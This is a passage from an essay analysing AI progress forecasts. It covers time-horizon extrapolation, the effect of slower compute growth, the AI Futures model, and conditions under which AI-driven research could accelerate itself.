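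Amodei wants developers to accept more of this delay. In his September essay, he proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could examine training as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes laws that would require testing, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. If these checks added four weeks to the illustrative 20-week cycle, they would cancel about two thirds of the time saved by faster coding.

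A developer can also finish a model and keep it for internal use. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Public releases would then become less frequent while companies' internal agents kept improving, and the time between releases would be a poor measure of the pace of research.

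## What limited inputs imply for forecasts

Forecasters usually start by extending a past trend to estimate when AI will gain a new ability. The date they get depends on whether chips, researchers and engineering keep growing as they did during that trend, and on how much of the research AI takes over.

### Extending the trend

Forecasts most often start from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. OpenAI's o1 could complete 39-minute software tasks half the time, and this horizon had been doubling every 218 days. A task that takes a person a month is about eight doublings longer, so the horizon should reach a month in late 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release in December 2024.

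This date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If o1's horizon had really been twice as long, the forecast date would be one doubling time, or 218 days, earlier. With the 131-day doubling time that METR later measured for the period since 2023, it would be almost two years earlier, in late 2027.

A trend over time also doesn't show what caused it, and extending it assumes that every input behind past growth will keep growing at the same rate. Simple extrapolation therefore leaves out two effects that Kwa and colleagues expected. They thought limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this, and that AI would speed up research once its time horizon reached tens of hours.

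### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on compute instead of time. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate *g*<sub>C</sub>, the two relations from the opening section imply that the time horizon eventually grows at

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If *γ*, *λ* and *β* stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

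To check that *γ* is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They estimated *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. One slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

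For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projection from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth drops to a fraction *f* of its old rate at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, a milestone that was due at time *t* slips by

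$$(t-t_0)\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

For example, if growth fell to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would slip by two years, and one due four years later would slip by eight. The delays get longer if *γ* falls as models grow. In a version that allows for this, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

OpenAI's projection is now over a year old, and laboratories have signed very large contracts since. But chip supply also points to a slowdown. If a laboratory's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, instead of fivefold, the horizon would grow at 57 per cent of its former rate, and its doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 230. The long lead times on power and buildings should give forecasters some warning of a slowdown.

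The main version of the forecast leaves labour out of research, so it rules out self-sustaining acceleration from AI labour. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent. But the version with human researchers also excludes the possibility of AI doing their work. The forecast therefore assumes that AI agents can't make up for a shortage of chips.

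### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model allows for slower growth in compute and staff, but also for AI that speeds up research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its developers describe a sequence that starts with coding. Coding labour, from people and AI, combines with experiment compute to determine how many experiments a project can run. Research taste multiplies the result:

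$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times X(\text{coding labour},\ \text{experiment compute})$$

The function *X* treats the two inputs as slight complements, with a median elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, with diminishing returns. This produces better AI, which supplies more coding labour and, eventually, research taste.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. After that, experiment compute becomes the limiting input, and further acceleration depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

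Suppose AI has automated all the research and only its research taste is still improving. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, so the acceleration fades. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, three doublings take 3.6 years. If each later one instead takes 30 per cent less time, research speed could double any number of times within about 3.3 years, until it reached some other limit.

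The same group's earlier model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. With median settings, the new model predicts one in December 2031. Limited inputs account for a large part of the change.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
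| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But if ideas get harder to find, that speedup fades.

The developers adjust the model's dates by judgement. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His 90th percentile is 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. These estimates date from December 2025, and a correction in January 2026 slightly changed the comparison with the old model.

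METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the model relies too heavily on time horizon. One parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's own test, the effect was smaller but still large. His date moves from 2029 to 2034 if doublings don't get easier, or to 2030 if they also take only about four months each.

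METR's simpler model treats coding and research taste as one skill. METR argues that direct measures such as uplift would narrow the range of forecast dates, and Kokotajlo would also prefer to extrapolate uplift if good data existed. But recent estimates of uplift range from 1.4 to 4, so using it may not make the forecast much more certain.

The assumption about taste is even harder to test, because the model extends it beyond the human range, where no data on human researchers can confirm it. In the model, a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the median taste. An AI three times as far above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, before the model's upper limit reduces it.

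### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if compute and human staff stopped growing. Their loop from better algorithms to better AI and back has three links, and acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times q \times s > 1$$

The return to research, *r*, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and equals *λ*/*β* in the opening section's formula. The second term, *q*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The third, *s*, is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

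They estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. For *s*, they use the ECI slope of 6.5. The condition then holds if *q* is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

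The actual return appears to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear uplift. If uplift then rose to the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey, the average return was

$$q = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, well below 1.

A product of 0.56 would still speed up progress. If an outside change raised efficiency by 1 per cent, the resulting improvement in AI would eventually add another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, with each round smaller than the last. The total gain would be about 2.3 per cent.

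### How easily the answer changes

The result is sensitive to two disputed numbers, the growth of efficiency and the present uplift. The table varies both, while holding the growth of research effort at threefold a year and the ECI slope at 6.5.

| Efficiency growth per year | Return needed per ECI point | Product with 4 times uplift | Product with 2 times uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
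| 6 times | 9% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold efficiency growth, the required return falls to about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent becomes enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If uplift is twofold rather than fourfold, the estimated return is only about 4 per cent, which isn't enough in any row. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate.

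The reversal also depends on keeping the slope at 6.5, which is hard to justify if efficiency grows tenfold. With the slope of about 2.7 calculated earlier for the extreme case, the product in the bottom row would fall from 1.18 to 0.49. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If research effort grew fivefold instead of threefold while efficiency still tripled, the required return would rise from 15 to about 23 per cent.

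Anthropic's survey also measured people's output, but research effort includes experiments as well as labour. If labour's exponent is 0.4, an illustrative value, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.7-fold, or about 3.5 per cent per ECI point. The product then stays below 1 even with tenfold efficiency growth.

However, an average over 16 points might not show a recent rise in the return. If all of the fourfold uplift came with the last eight points, the current return would be about 17 per cent, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return probably is increasing, so the product could soon exceed 1 even if it is below 1 when calculated over the whole period.

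They also suggest estimating *q* from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, *q* equals the share of research spending that goes on inference for agents, multiplied by the value of better agents relative to more agents. Older estimates put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. If agents took a tenth of research spending, *q* would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent would take at least half the budget. This method could underestimate *q* if laboratories haven't yet adjusted their budgets to much better agents, but it is another reason to doubt the 9 per cent figure.

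Cunningham and colleagues regard the slope as the best-measured term and say they have almost no evidence about *q*, which is therefore the least-known value. The return to research is also poorly known, because efficiency estimates vary widely and laboratories don't publish how they divide their research spending.

### More agents and more capable agents

A single capability score can't distinguish an AI that does more kinds of research from one that does the same work with fewer chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates the two improvements, defining capability as the share of research tasks AI can do and efficiency as the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

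With a fixed supply of chips and people, acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory can run ever more agents, but the tasks that still need people hold up the work. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The two conditions are

$$\frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k\,w\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

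Here *g*<sub>*ν*</sub>, *g*<sub>R</sub> and *g*<sub>*h*</sub> are the growth rates of efficiency, research labour and time horizon. The share of horizon growth that comes from software is *w*, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. *k* depends on how much work lies in long tasks. Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31 from the tasks METR uses, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

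Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the first only narrowly. Both held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. He stresses that this isn't a probability of acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is the more dependable result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

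The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration first. This omission may also inflate the efficiency return. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth of research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. If he used the threefold growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, and the condition would fail. He also counts research taste beyond the best human's only as an efficiency gain, so the model excludes the kind of acceleration that the AI Futures Project considers most likely.

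### Revenue that pays for more compute

In practice, compute grows as AI improves, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips to train even better ones, run more experiments and operate more agents. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition by adding this loop to the one through algorithms. The condition is met if the two loops total more than 1, even if neither does alone.

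They don't calibrate the larger condition, but their sources allow a rough check on part of it. If AI companies' revenue triples each year while the frontier gains 14 ECI points, each point comes with about 8 per cent more revenue. A 1 per cent increase in training compute adds about 0.065 points, and so comes with about 0.51 per cent more revenue. If compute grows in proportion to revenue, the strength of this loop is 0.51. Adding the 0.56 from algorithms brings the total above 1, even without the extra compute for research.

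In that calculation, all revenue growth comes from better models. If half came from customers adopting models that already existed, the loop's strength would be about 0.25 and the total would fall below 1. The assumption that compute grows in proportion to revenue is also doubtful. Investors still finance much of the laboratories' spending, so compute can grow before revenue does, or stop growing when investors lose confidence. If every laboratory spends more while factories can't expand, part of the money only raises prices.

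The revenue loop is slower than the algorithm loop because a laboratory can adopt a better training method within weeks but may wait years for a data center with power. The revenue loop could therefore support faster progress over several years without causing a sudden jump.

Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts with about $20 billion for frontier AI companies at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. At that rate, their combined revenue would be about $82 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic alone reached an annualised $81 billion in October, so revenue is ahead of the extrapolation. But a few years of fast growth are weak evidence of whether customers would ever spend $100 trillion, and the developers give this method less weight than their model.

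### What separates fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of fast progress depend mainly on AI supplying research talent as well as implementation. Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, could automate nearly all AI research. They might then find solutions to remaining weaknesses, such as the large number of examples they need to learn from. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

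The strongest evidence for this view is how quickly agents have taken over engineering and begun to make useful research choices. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that is evidence against it. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent. The agents' result comes from a single run and may not be typical, but it suggests that extra agents can run out of good ideas while there is still work to do.

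Forecasters who expect slow progress usually treat compute as the decisive input. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues project come from slower growth in training and experiment compute, and scale-dependent algorithms would make them harder to avoid. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before coding agents improved greatly in 2026.

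Even some forecasters who expected fast AI progress thought limited compute would slow it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the acceleration since 2024 came largely from scaling up RL, which companies couldn't keep doing at the same pace once RL made up most of their training compute. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate at about that time. The ECI shows no such slowdown up to September 2026, but it can't be used to tell whether laboratories found more compute for RL or used it better.

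A forecast can also predict research progress correctly but misjudge its effects. If two steps in a training run cost the same and agents make one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, as in Amdahl's law. Progress then speeds up for a while and stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect them first in work that a computer can check, such as speeding up code. AI could then improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at jobs where success is harder to measure.
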